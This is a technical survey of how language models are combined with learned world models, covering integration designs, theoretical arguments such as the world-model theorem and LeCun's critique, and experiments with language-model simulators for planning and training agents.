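# Combining language models with learned world models: approaches, signs of integration and timelines

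## What language models and world models do, and four ways to join them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a document. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the document and repeating. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. For example, it might predict what a robot's camera will show after the arm moves, or what a computer will return after someone types a command. Companies now run language models as agents that edit files, operate browsers and execute programs. Researchers want to join the two kinds of model mainly because an agent that cannot predict the result of a command has to run it to find out.

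### Two prediction tasks

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then usually train it further to follow instructions or to act. The first stage has a single objective. For a text consisting of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the network learns

p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of the whole document.

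World models need a little more notation. At step t an agent receives an observation o_t, such as a camera image or the output of a command, and takes an action a_t. The history h_t contains everything the agent has observed and done so far, up to and including o_t. For a world model that takes actions into account, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the task as learning

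p(o_(t+1) | h_t, a_t),

the probability of each possible next observation given the history and the action. The part of the agent that chooses the action is the policy, π(a_t | h_t, g), where g stands for the task.

When observations are text, world modeling is a case of next-token prediction. Suppose the next observation is a terminal printout of m tokens, y_1 to y_m. By the chain rule of probability,

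p(o_(t+1) | h_t, a_t) = p(y_1 | h_t, a_t) × p(y_2 | h_t, a_t, y_1) × … × p(y_m | h_t, a_t, y_1, …, y_(m−1)).

If we write the history and the action as text, every factor on the right becomes the probability of a token given the tokens before it, which is what a language model computes. Zhu infers that a transcript that runs task, observation, action, observation, action can train one network to learn both a policy, from the action tokens, and a world model, from the observation tokens. If the transcript instead puts each new observation before the action that led to it, the same procedure yields a network that first predicts a future and then infers the action that would bring it about.

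This equivalence concerns only the form of the task and does not guarantee good answers. Zhu cautions that ordinary training on text does not ensure reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long sequences. One reason is that a forum post reporting that a command worked describes a command somebody chose to run on a machine where it made sense. A world model must also predict the results of commands that no sensible person would have run there.

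### A command that may fill the disk

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, includes the following scenario in its instructions for a simulated terminal. An agent has to get a machine-learning program running on a server with 2 GB of free disk space, and the program needs PyTorch, a large software library. The download finishes, but the unpacking stops with the message "No space left on device", leaving the temporary directory full. The downloaded files stay in the cache, so the server has less free space than before the attempt.

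A policy alone maps the history to a command. In most transcripts the reply to a missing library is to install it, so the agent issues the install command and learns that the disk is full only from the error message. If the training transcripts contained enough full disks, the policy may learn to check free space first. But it may do this without computing what would happen if it skipped the check, and it may fail to check in a situation that looks different from those in training.

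With a world model, the agent can predict the results of several commands before running any of them. For the full installation, the model predicts the error. For a smaller version of PyTorch that works without a graphics card, it predicts that the installation will succeed but the program will run slowly. Each predicted sequence of states and actions is called a rollout, and the agent runs the command whose rollout ends best.

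That assumes the transcript already shows how much space is free, which it often will not. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that terminal output includes error messages and the contents of some files, but not the whole file system. The world model should then predict a probability, and small differences in it matter. Suppose a full disk takes an hour to repair and checking the free space takes ten seconds. Checking saves time on average if the chance of filling the disk exceeds about 0.3 percent (ten seconds divided by an hour). An agent whose world model puts the chance at 1 percent will therefore check, while one whose model puts it at 0.1 percent will install without checking. Both models would give a successful installation as the most likely outcome, so a test that scored only the most likely outcome would rate them equal.

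Some wrong predictions do more harm than others. If the model wrongly predicts that the disk will fill up, the agent wastes some time, or does real damage if it deletes files to make room that it did not need. If the model wrongly predicts that there is enough space, the disk fills up, and every other program on the server that has to write to it may fail. Errors also accumulate, because each step of a rollout takes the previous prediction as its input. After one wrongly predicted success, the model predicts the remaining steps from a state that the server is not in.

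*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger called model bias, in which a policy trained inside an inaccurate model learns to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, an agent that practiced only on simulated servers whose disks never filled up would learn that installing software is always safe.

The Qwen Team examined the turns in which an agent explicitly predicted the environment's reply in its written reasoning. Before training in prediction, 69.9 percent of these forecasts matched what happened, and afterwards 78.3 percent did.

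### Text, pixels or latent states

A terminal returns text, which suits a language model, and many other environments can be described in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers phones, browsers and desktop computers by using structured text to describe what is on the screen. *MLE-World* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning experiments, predicting a program's terminal output before the program is run. The weakness of text is that descriptions omit details. For example, a world model that receives a list of buttons cannot predict that one of them will cover another.

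Other world models predict the pixels in the next frames of a video. Zhu notes that a robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while an image contains hundreds of thousands or millions of values, so predicting images gives a network far more to learn from in each example. It also takes a lot of computation, much of which goes into details that no decision depends on.

The remaining option is to predict a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation. An encoder turns the history into a short list of numbers z_t, and the world model learns p(z_(t+1) | z_t, a_t). In a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the encoder reduced each frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. An agent can plan with such a model by encoding its goal in the same way and searching for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state is closest to the encoded goal. It usually carries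 out only the first action, observes the result and plans again, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, belongs to this family. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of relying on language models, proposed it in 2022. A model that generates pixels learns by comparing its predicted frame with the real one. A JEPA instead passes the real frame through an encoder and compares its prediction with the resulting representation, so it doesn't have to generate pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage with a field of grass, where a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of every blade. A pixel model is penalized for errors in both, whereas a JEPA's encoder can leave out the detail of the grass.

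The same freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same representation, making prediction perfect but useless. Assran and colleagues guard against this by taking the target representations from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the prediction error does not directly adjust. In the first training stage, the network learns to fill in missing parts of video clips, without using actions. In the second, a predictor learns the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which makes planning possible.

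### An old idea and a loose name

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces world models back to philosophical accounts of mental models, including Kenneth Craik's from 1943. Early AI planners relied on world models that people wrote by hand. One example, cited in *Business World Model* (2026), is a 1971 system by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson that listed the preconditions and effects of every action. In 1990 Schmidhuber proposed a learned world model, in which a controller is paired with a module that predicts future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) let an agent learn from a model's predictions as well as from real experience. Ha and Schmidhuber later trained policies entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a game, then transferred them to the game itself. The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues moved this training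 into latent states. Without human data, the third version of Dreamer solved more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, according to *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

The term "world model" took on more meanings as the idea spread. Ding and colleagues find two main senses in the literature, an internal representation for understanding the world and a tool for predicting its future. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robotic manipulation, contrasts the chip company Nvidia's definition, in which a world model generates video, with Hafner's, which centers on latent states and actions. Chu and colleagues observe that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether an agent performs better with it, so two papers can both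 report progress even though their results can't be compared.

From here on, "world model" means a learned model that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from its history and, in most cases, an action. A video generator that accepts no actions is a video predictor, even if its output is realistic. A language model's knowledge of geography or board games counts as a world model only to the extent that the network can use it to make such predictions. Fidelity means how closely the predictions match what the real environment does. High fidelity does not guarantee usefulness, since a simulated terminal could reproduce every line of an installation log correctly except an important one about the disk.

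### Four ways to join them

*Language Models Meet World Models*, the abstract of a 2023 NeurIPS tutorial, made an early distinction between language models that use an external world model and those that learn an internal one. Systems can be divided more finely into four types by where the world model sits: the language model is itself the simulator; the language model consults or directs a separate world model; one network learns both to act and to predict; or a predictive model does the planning, with language as its input and output.

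In the simplest arrangement, the language model itself is the simulator: it takes text describing an action and produces text describing the result. On the crowded server, it would receive a description of the machine, the transcript so far and the install command, and it would write the error message. An agent can use these replies to compare commands before acting. It can also practice thousands of tasks in the simulator. This is called training in simulation, which means reinforcement learning in which a world model replaces the real environment. A separate checker can supply the reward this training needs by judging the simulated outcome. Trainers also have unusual control over what the agent encounters, because they can instruct the simulator to include a full disk whenever they want.

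Alternatively, the world model is a separate component that the language model either consults or directs. When the language model consults the world model, it still makes the decisions itself. It sends the current situation with one or more candidate actions, and considers the predicted screen, video or score it gets back before choosing. It must also decide when to consult the world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes agents that could either act or simulate first. Many seldom simulated, and those that did often produced only one future or overrode the result with their own confident reasoning.

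When a language model directs the separate component, it also hands over part of the decision. The language model sets a goal, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and a planner uses the world model to work out the movements. Ding and colleagues report a borderline case in which GPT-4 writes the world model as a formal list of actions and their effects, much as Fikes and Nilsson did by hand, and a conventional planning program searches it.

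In joint training, one network learns both to act and to predict, so no messages need to pass between separate models. The two tasks share parameters, so an error in predicting the terminal's reply adjusts the weights that later choose a command. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning for terminal agents updates the network only on the tokens of its own commands, although the transcript already contains the terminal's replies. Their method trains on the replies too, so the network learns from "No space left on device" even when the agent fails the task. After joint training, the network may write out a forecast before it acts, or act without one. Zhu cites a robot model, Fast-WAM, that learned both tasks and then performed competitively without generating any future frames.

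Finally, a predictive model can do the planning while language serves as its input and output. The parts mostly exchange latent states. An encoder converts a sentence into numbers that the world model processes like any other observation, the model runs its rollouts in latent states, and the system produces words only to report output. Ding and colleagues describe Dynalang, an agent that predicts representations of future text and images and learns to act from imagined rollouts.

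*The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) uses a language model only to write the output text. An adapter feeds it the latent state of a separately trained model of consumer behavior, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The system models the structure of a market but does not plan actions. Assran and colleagues also connected their video encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about videos, but they controlled robot arms by planning toward goal images, without language input.

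One method can be used in several of these arrangements. The Qwen Team, for example, trained language models to predict environments, used one as a simulator in which a different agent practiced, and in another experiment had a model with this training act as the agent. The arrangement determines what an outsider can check. If the world model is separate, researchers can disconnect it, which they call an ablation. If the agent then makes the same decisions, the world model was contributing nothing to them. A jointly trained network has no part to disconnect, so the comparable experiment is to train a second network without the prediction task and see whether it makes different decisions.

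## Theoretical arguments about whether a language model needs a separate world model

According to a theorem from Google DeepMind, an agent that can handle enough different tasks must already contain a model of its environment. A sufficiently capable language model agent would then have a world model even if nobody built one for it. Yann LeCun thinks that language models will not acquire a good model of the physical world from text, and that engineers therefore have to build one on different principles. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem is about agents that are already competent, and LeCun doubts that training on text can produce such agents.

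### What the theorem proves

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent can react intelligently to what it senses without learning how its environment works. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that this is impossible for one large class of agents.

Their idealized environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes. The agent always sees the whole current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

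The simplest goals require certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n consists of n of these sub-goals in a fixed order. A goal can also combine several alternative sequences, so that completing any one of them is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent may sometimes fail, but on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

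The proof shows how to work out probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that installing the library on the crowded server fills the disk with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to discover that number. The researcher asks the agent to run the installation 20 times, restoring the server after each attempt, and end up with either at most r full disks or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. It can't influence the count, so its best choice is the likelier alternative. The chance of at most five full disks is 42 percent, so when r is 5 a perfect agent picks "more than five". The chance of at most six is 61 percent, so when r is 6 it picks "at most six". The researcher raises r one step at a time, sees the agent switch at 6, and divides by 20 to get 0.3.

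With an imperfect agent the switch is less precise. If δ is 0.4, the agent may choose wrongly at both 5 and 6, because the worse alternative still offers more than 60 percent of the best available chance. The switch can then come anywhere from 5 to 7, which puts the estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. More repetitions narrow the range, but they also make the goal deeper. For an estimate P̂ of a transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that

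|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a transition has probability one half. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) on goals of depth 101 reveals that probability to within 7.5 percentage points. If the agent achieves only 10% (δ = 0.9), the bound widens to 22 points at the same depth but shrinks to 2.2 points at depth 10,001. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model, even if its success rate is far below the best possible.

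The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the true chance of filling the disk is 1 percent. At depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 1.5 percentage points, so it might be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether the risk is 1 percent or zero. The depth must reach about 450 before the theorem guarantees enough precision to place the risk above 0.3 percent, the point at which checking the disk first becomes worthwhile.

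The result from Richens and colleagues does not guarantee that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes have a world model. They construct an agent that is optimal at every one-step goal, yet nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. A network that predicts one token at a time can still have a world model, because it outputs more than a choice. A language model predicting a terminal's reply outputs the transition probabilities, which are a world model to the extent that they are accurate.

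Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result does not require agents to be competent at every goal, at least in an environment this small.

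### Where the model sits, and what the agent can see

The proof does not depend on how the agent is built. The model could be a separate module or be spread through the weights of one network. The agent could even be a table listing the right action for every history and goal. A researcher with enough queries could extract the transition probabilities from the table, but the agent would never compute a forecast. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. Zhu notes that even an ordinary policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

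Supporters of quite different designs can therefore cite the theorem. Richens and colleagues think it removes a main attraction of training agents without a world model, since learning one is unavoidable. The Qwen Team cites it in *Qwen-AgentWorld* as grounds for training language models to predict environments. The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a world model, but not that adding a prediction task makes an agent competent, or that the agent will consult its predictions. The Qwen Team also argues that, in principle, an agent that can predict feedback before acting will do at least as well as one that can't. In practice, agents offered a simulator have often ignored it or overridden its results.

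The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes many situations where foresight matters most. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state, so repeating the action and counting the outcomes would not recover the probability of that loss from the agent's choices.

A terminal agent also sees only printed output, whereas Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption, along with the requirement that the agent never act at random. If the agent can act at random, the proof works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half of the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about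 the environment.

Cifuentes points out a limitation of the extension to hidden states. The result holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. The agent can reach the goals in the proof by moving at random, since it will eventually pass through the right states without recognizing them. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first choice, between the two alternatives. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

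If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent does not need to know the true dynamics. Language agents are often in this position, because their training rewards what a checker can observe, such as a passing test. Nobody has yet worked out which transitions such an agent must learn. Cifuentes did relax another requirement of the original result by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

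### LeCun's case against relying on text

In his 2022 position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines can learn, largely by observation, to represent the world, predict it and act in it, and how they can plan at several levels of abstraction and over several time scales. He proposes a set of trainable modules around a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations of future observations without generating the observations themselves.

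Part of LeCun's case is that people rarely write down what every reader knows from experience, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. Text therefore contains exceptions and explanations but few ordinary events, and a larger model trained on the same text has the same gap. At a conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

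Whether a language model needs a separate world model depends on whether text lacks information that its decisions require. Text surely lacks such information for a robot holding a cup, but a terminal agent receives the environment's actual output as text. Comparing the amounts of text and visual data would not settle the question, since LeCun himself thinks most visual detail is useless for prediction.

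Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes LeCun's broader claims that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions" and that scaling them up to human-level intelligence is an illusion. The first claim is too strong for text environments, since most of the Qwen model's explicit forecasts were right even before it had any special training in prediction.

LeCun argues that a model shouldn't have to predict every detail correctly, because the world is too unpredictable. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a JEPA's training preserves only the information that helps to predict another representation.

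*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that connects a JEPA's training error to how far its plans fall short of the best ones. A larger latent state leaves out less information but needs more data to learn. In the paper's experiments, latent prediction held up better when observations were unpredictable and when planning tasks were hard.

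### Do errors compound?

LeCun also objects to how language models generate text. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake affects everything after it. If each token independently has a probability e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)^n of being correct.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
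| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions describe a writer who never rereads anything. Language models can notice a mistake in their own reasoning and correct it, and an agent that runs a faulty program gets an error message. Let c be the probability that a token brings a derailed answer back on track. The probability of being on track after n tokens is then

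p_n = c/(c + e) + (e/(c + e)) × (1 − c − e)^n.

When c is zero, this is LeCun's formula. With e at 1 percent and c at 10 percent, p_n settles at about 91 percent and is still there after 1,000 tokens, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004 percent. This formula also no longer assumes independence, because the chance that the answer is sound at one token depends on whether it was sound at the previous token.

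Dependence can also make matters worse, because a model that treats its own mistake as fact will build on it, which lowers c. Some errors also allow no recovery. If each of an agent's actions has a 0.1 percent chance of doing irreversible damage, the original formula applies, and the chance of damage over 200 actions is 18 percent. This is a good argument for predicting the results of dangerous actions before taking them, but it does not show that the predictor has to be a JEPA.

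World model rollouts also drift over long runs. *PAN* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a video world model, states that this drift remains unsolved in every world model architecture. The advantage of a latent model is that it takes fewer steps. It can predict the result of a command in one step, where a language model may write 500 tokens, although each latent step may carry a larger error.

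*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that, for JEPA models, the accuracy of single-step predictions is a poor guide to how well an agent plans. A model can be slightly wrong everywhere without changing any decision, or be wrong in one place that ruins the plan, so no formula that contains only the per-step error e and the number of steps n can predict how well an agent will plan.

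### Replies from those who would keep the language model

The most direct reply to LeCun is that predicting text about the world forces a network to represent the world. To predict accurately how likely the error "No space left on device" is, a network has to track how much disk space earlier commands used. Further training rewards it for tracking more such facts, as long as they affect the text. Researchers have looked for these internal world models in studies of board games and map navigation, with mixed results, and Chu and colleagues cite work in which incoherence persisted as models got larger. The reply is convincing for facts that often change what people write, but weak for cases like the tilting cup.

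*Imagine, Don't Narrate* offers evidence for both sides. It tests models on conversations in which hidden factors, such as trust, change in a known way. Three text-generating models with 117 to 350 million parameters all learned these dynamics internally, but their written forecasts had lost 89 to 100 percent of the signal by the fifth step. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may write better forecasts. If the result holds for larger models too, a language model might need a better way to read out its own predictions more than it needs a separate world model.

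Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes an intermediate view. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he says he is certain that large foundation models, which include language models, will be a key component of artificial general intelligence. The only question he leaves open is whether they will be enough on their own, and he leans toward thinking that one or two more breakthroughs are needed. He rejects LeCun's description of such models as a dead end, but he considers world models essential for long-term planning and describes a robot that imagines many possible trajectories before it moves. Google plans to combine video, images and other modalities in one model, so in his account adding world modeling does not require a separate network.

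Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, is less categorical than the company's founder, LeCun, and calls world models complementary to language models.

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) agree with LeCun that agents need world models but disagree with him about how to train them. They want a model that can simulate every possibility an agent could act on. Their design has an enhanced language model at its core, mixes discrete symbols with continuous representations, and keeps a generative training loss, which requires the model to produce the observation itself.

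They object first that purely latent prediction risks collapse, in which the encoder represents every frame identically. Liu and colleagues, whose team Xing leads, add that good predictions of observations imply good predictions of representations, but not the reverse. They also argue that reconstruction need not be perfect to be useful. *PAN* blurs the preceding stretch of video before continuing it, so that the model relies on lasting features such as which objects are present.

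Collapse is a practical difficulty that the usual remedies don't fully remove. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* reports that the slowly changing copy of the encoder that JEPAs use for stability can itself make prediction trivial early in training. The objection that JEPAs lose information is less decisive, because they are meant to discard detail, and this is a problem only if they discard the wrong detail. A small warning light on a machine may have little influence on a latent representation, but it also covers few pixels, so a model that generates pixels is penalized little for getting it wrong. Neither kind of loss measures which details a decision depends on.

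Direct comparisons have not settled whether reconstruction or latent prediction works better. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) added some of the latent prediction terms that JEPAs use to reconstruction models, and did not categorically favor either approach. Adding *PAN* to a planning agent raised task success by 26.7 and 23.4 percent on two kinds of planning, while some other world models made the same agent worse. However, *PAN* differs from those models in much more than its loss, so these results don't isolate the loss's effect.

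Xing's team also makes the clearest argument for keeping the world model separate. It argues that predicting what will happen requires training on observed outcomes, while choosing what to do requires training on rewards. Liu and colleagues warn that a network trained on both will start to predict the outcomes that earn rewards. The danger is plausible, but two networks are not mathematically necessary, since one network can learn the probabilities of both outcomes and actions from the same transcript. A separate world model can also be built from a language model, as the predictor inside *PAN* was.

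### Predictions that an experiment could check

All of these positions are compatible with the theorem, so confirming it again would not decide between them. They differ on what further training will achieve. If LeCun is right about text, models trained only on text should stop improving at physical predictions that people seldom write down, however large the models become. If the reply is right, the models' errors on these predictions should keep falling. A fair test would describe the situations in words, check predictions against outcomes measured in a laboratory, and include a model also trained on video.

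Researchers can test the compounding argument by inserting a mistake into an agent's transcript and counting how often the agent recovers. LeCun's formula implies that the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as tasks get longer. If agents can recover, the success rate should level off instead, except on tasks where a wrong action can't be undone.

Researchers comparing latent with generative training would have to keep the data, network size and amount of compute fixed and change only the loss. LeCun's argument implies that the latent model's advantage in planning will grow as they add irrelevant motion to the scene, while Xing's implies that the latent model will do worse than the generative one when success depends on a detail its encoder has dropped. A third model, trained to predict only what changes the value of an action, would show whether both losses train models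 to predict the wrong things.

Researchers could test the argument for separation by measuring calibration. They would train one network to predict and then to earn rewards, keep a frozen copy from before the reward training, and have both forecast the results of the same commands. If Xing's team is right, the rewarded network should become too optimistic. For example, of the commands it gives a 1 percent chance of filling the disk, clearly more than 1 percent would fill it. The frozen copy's forecasts should be more accurate.

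## Experiments with language models trained as simulators

A language model can simulate an environment by predicting, in text, how the environment would respond to an agent's action. Researchers first used such simulators for planning, in which an agent compares predicted outcomes before taking one real action. They now also use them to train agents, which may not act in the real environment until the final test. For planning, the simulator needs to rank a few actions correctly. Training is more demanding because the agent changes as it learns and keeps trying actions that weren't in the simulator's training data.

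### Searching through imagined outcomes

Early systems relied on prompting alone. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to make one language model, LLaMA-33B, propose actions and predict the state each action would lead to. They tested the method, RAP (reasoning via planning), on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks.

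RAP builds a tree of imagined states by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each round starts at the current state and follows the most promising branch, choosing at every state s the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Q(s, a) is the estimated reward still to come after the action, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. The weight w sets how strongly the search favors actions it has seldom tried. At the end of the branch, the language model proposes new actions and predicts their results until it solves the puzzle or reaches a depth limit. The search then uses the rewards it found to update Q along the whole path.

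With 20 rounds of search, RAP solved every puzzle that needed two moves, 88 percent of those that needed four and 42 percent of those that needed six. The same model writing plans directly solved 17, 2 and 0 percent. Drawing ten plans and counting a success if any worked gave only 23, 7 and 0 percent, so extra attempts alone do not explain the difference. Across all puzzles, RAP averaged 64 percent, while GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved about 48 percent by writing plans directly. However, RAP had help that an agent on a real server would lack. Hao and colleagues supplied the legal moves in each state, and part of the reward counted how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state met.

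Trial and error is risky on the web because an agent can't take back a submitted order. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore had a language model predict the results of actions before the agent took them. Their system, WebDreamer, proposes several clicks or text entries and briefly describes how each would change the page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent takes the action with the highest average score, checks the real page and repeats the process.

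| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, untrained 7B simulator | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, trained 7B simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

These test sets are small, so the 11-point gain on Online-Mind2Web amounts to 11 tasks out of 100. The two rows for the simulator with 7 billion parameters (7B) are the most informative because the planning procedure is the same in both. With the untrained simulator, planning did slightly worse than no simulation on two of the three tests. After Gu and colleagues trained the simulator on 3.1 million examples, planning helped on all three. They collected the examples by letting a program take random actions on websites and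 having a larger model describe what changed.

Tree search on real pages worked better than WebDreamer but was possible only on VisualWebArena, whose sites run in a sandbox that can be reset. It was also slower, taking 749 seconds for a task on the classified-ads site, compared with 184 seconds for WebDreamer and 68 seconds with neither method. WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead, which suggests that its predictions were not accurate enough to base further predictions on.

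### Fidelity of one step and consistency of whole tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, studied when such predictions become reliable. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate five text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (elementary science experiments), TextWorld (text adventure games), WebShop (an imitation shopping site) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools). GPT-4o played 40,000 episodes in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop. The researchers kept the failed episodes because a simulator must also predict what happens after a mistake.

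In the fidelity test, the simulator received a real history and the next action. Its prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's reply exactly and correctly stated whether the task was now complete.

| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
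| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

The table overstates how much better the trained model predicts events than the prompted one. A prompted model scores zero if it predicts the right event in the wrong words, and it can learn some of an environment's stock phrases from three examples. The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on a full description of the starting state, which Li and colleagues gave the simulator but agents don't have. This is reasonable for training, where the researchers decide what is in each drawer, but an agent planning in an unfamiliar house would have to predict a drawer's contents before opening it.

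High fidelity at each step does not guarantee that a whole simulated task makes sense. Li and colleagues therefore let agents complete tasks inside the simulator, replayed the same actions in the real environment and calculated

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent acting in the real environment.

With the Qwen simulator, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. WebShop's search results were the main difficulty, because a simulator can't predict which products a real search would return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

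An average ratio can hide large simulator errors for particular agents. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, won every TextWorld game inside the simulator, but the same actions won only 69 percent of the games when replayed in the real environment.

### Limits set by complexity and coverage

The amount of training data a simulator needed depended on the environment. In ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules. In WebShop, accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes. In StableToolBench, it was still improving at 160,000 samples, and it also kept rising with model size. Rearranged rooms and new room types in ALFWorld reduced accuracy only slightly, so the simulator had learned more than the specific layouts in its training data.

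Simulators were less reliable with agents that behaved differently from the one in their training data. GPT-4o-mini often took actions that GPT-4o would not have taken, and its consistency ratio was frequently below 0.7. To address this in SciWorld, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 training episodes from GPT-4o with 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, even though it was not one of the four.

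The evidence for this remedy is weaker than that example suggests. Across the four agents that had supplied no training data, success inside the simulator rose from 25.9 to 43.5 percent, while the success of the replayed actions barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 percent. These agents succeeded 37.2 percent of the time in the real environment, so the simulator went from too hard to too easy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did supply training data, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Broader coverage helped the weakest agent most but did not make the simulator more accurate for every agent.

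Simulators still helped agents with irreversible decisions. In WebShop, the episode ends when the agent checks out, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 percent, a gain that they highlight in the July 2026 version. Every agent improved, but more checks were not always better. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent with two checks, but only to 25.6 percent with fifty. Li and colleagues attribute this to the checks filling the agent's history with simulated events, which changes how it behaves.

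The simulators also produced training examples. A model trained on 1,000 successful simulated episodes did about as well in SciWorld as one trained on 1,000 real ones, and training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

### How far ahead to imagine

If errors at each step were independent, a three-step rollout from the trained Qwen simulator would be correct at every step 99.6 percent of the time in ALFWorld and 49 percent in WebShop. How far ahead an agent should plan therefore depends on the environment, and it can also vary within a task. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses a planning depth K, which can be zero, before every action. The agent and a trained simulator then produce K imagined steps, and the agent checks them for progress or trouble before choosing its real action.

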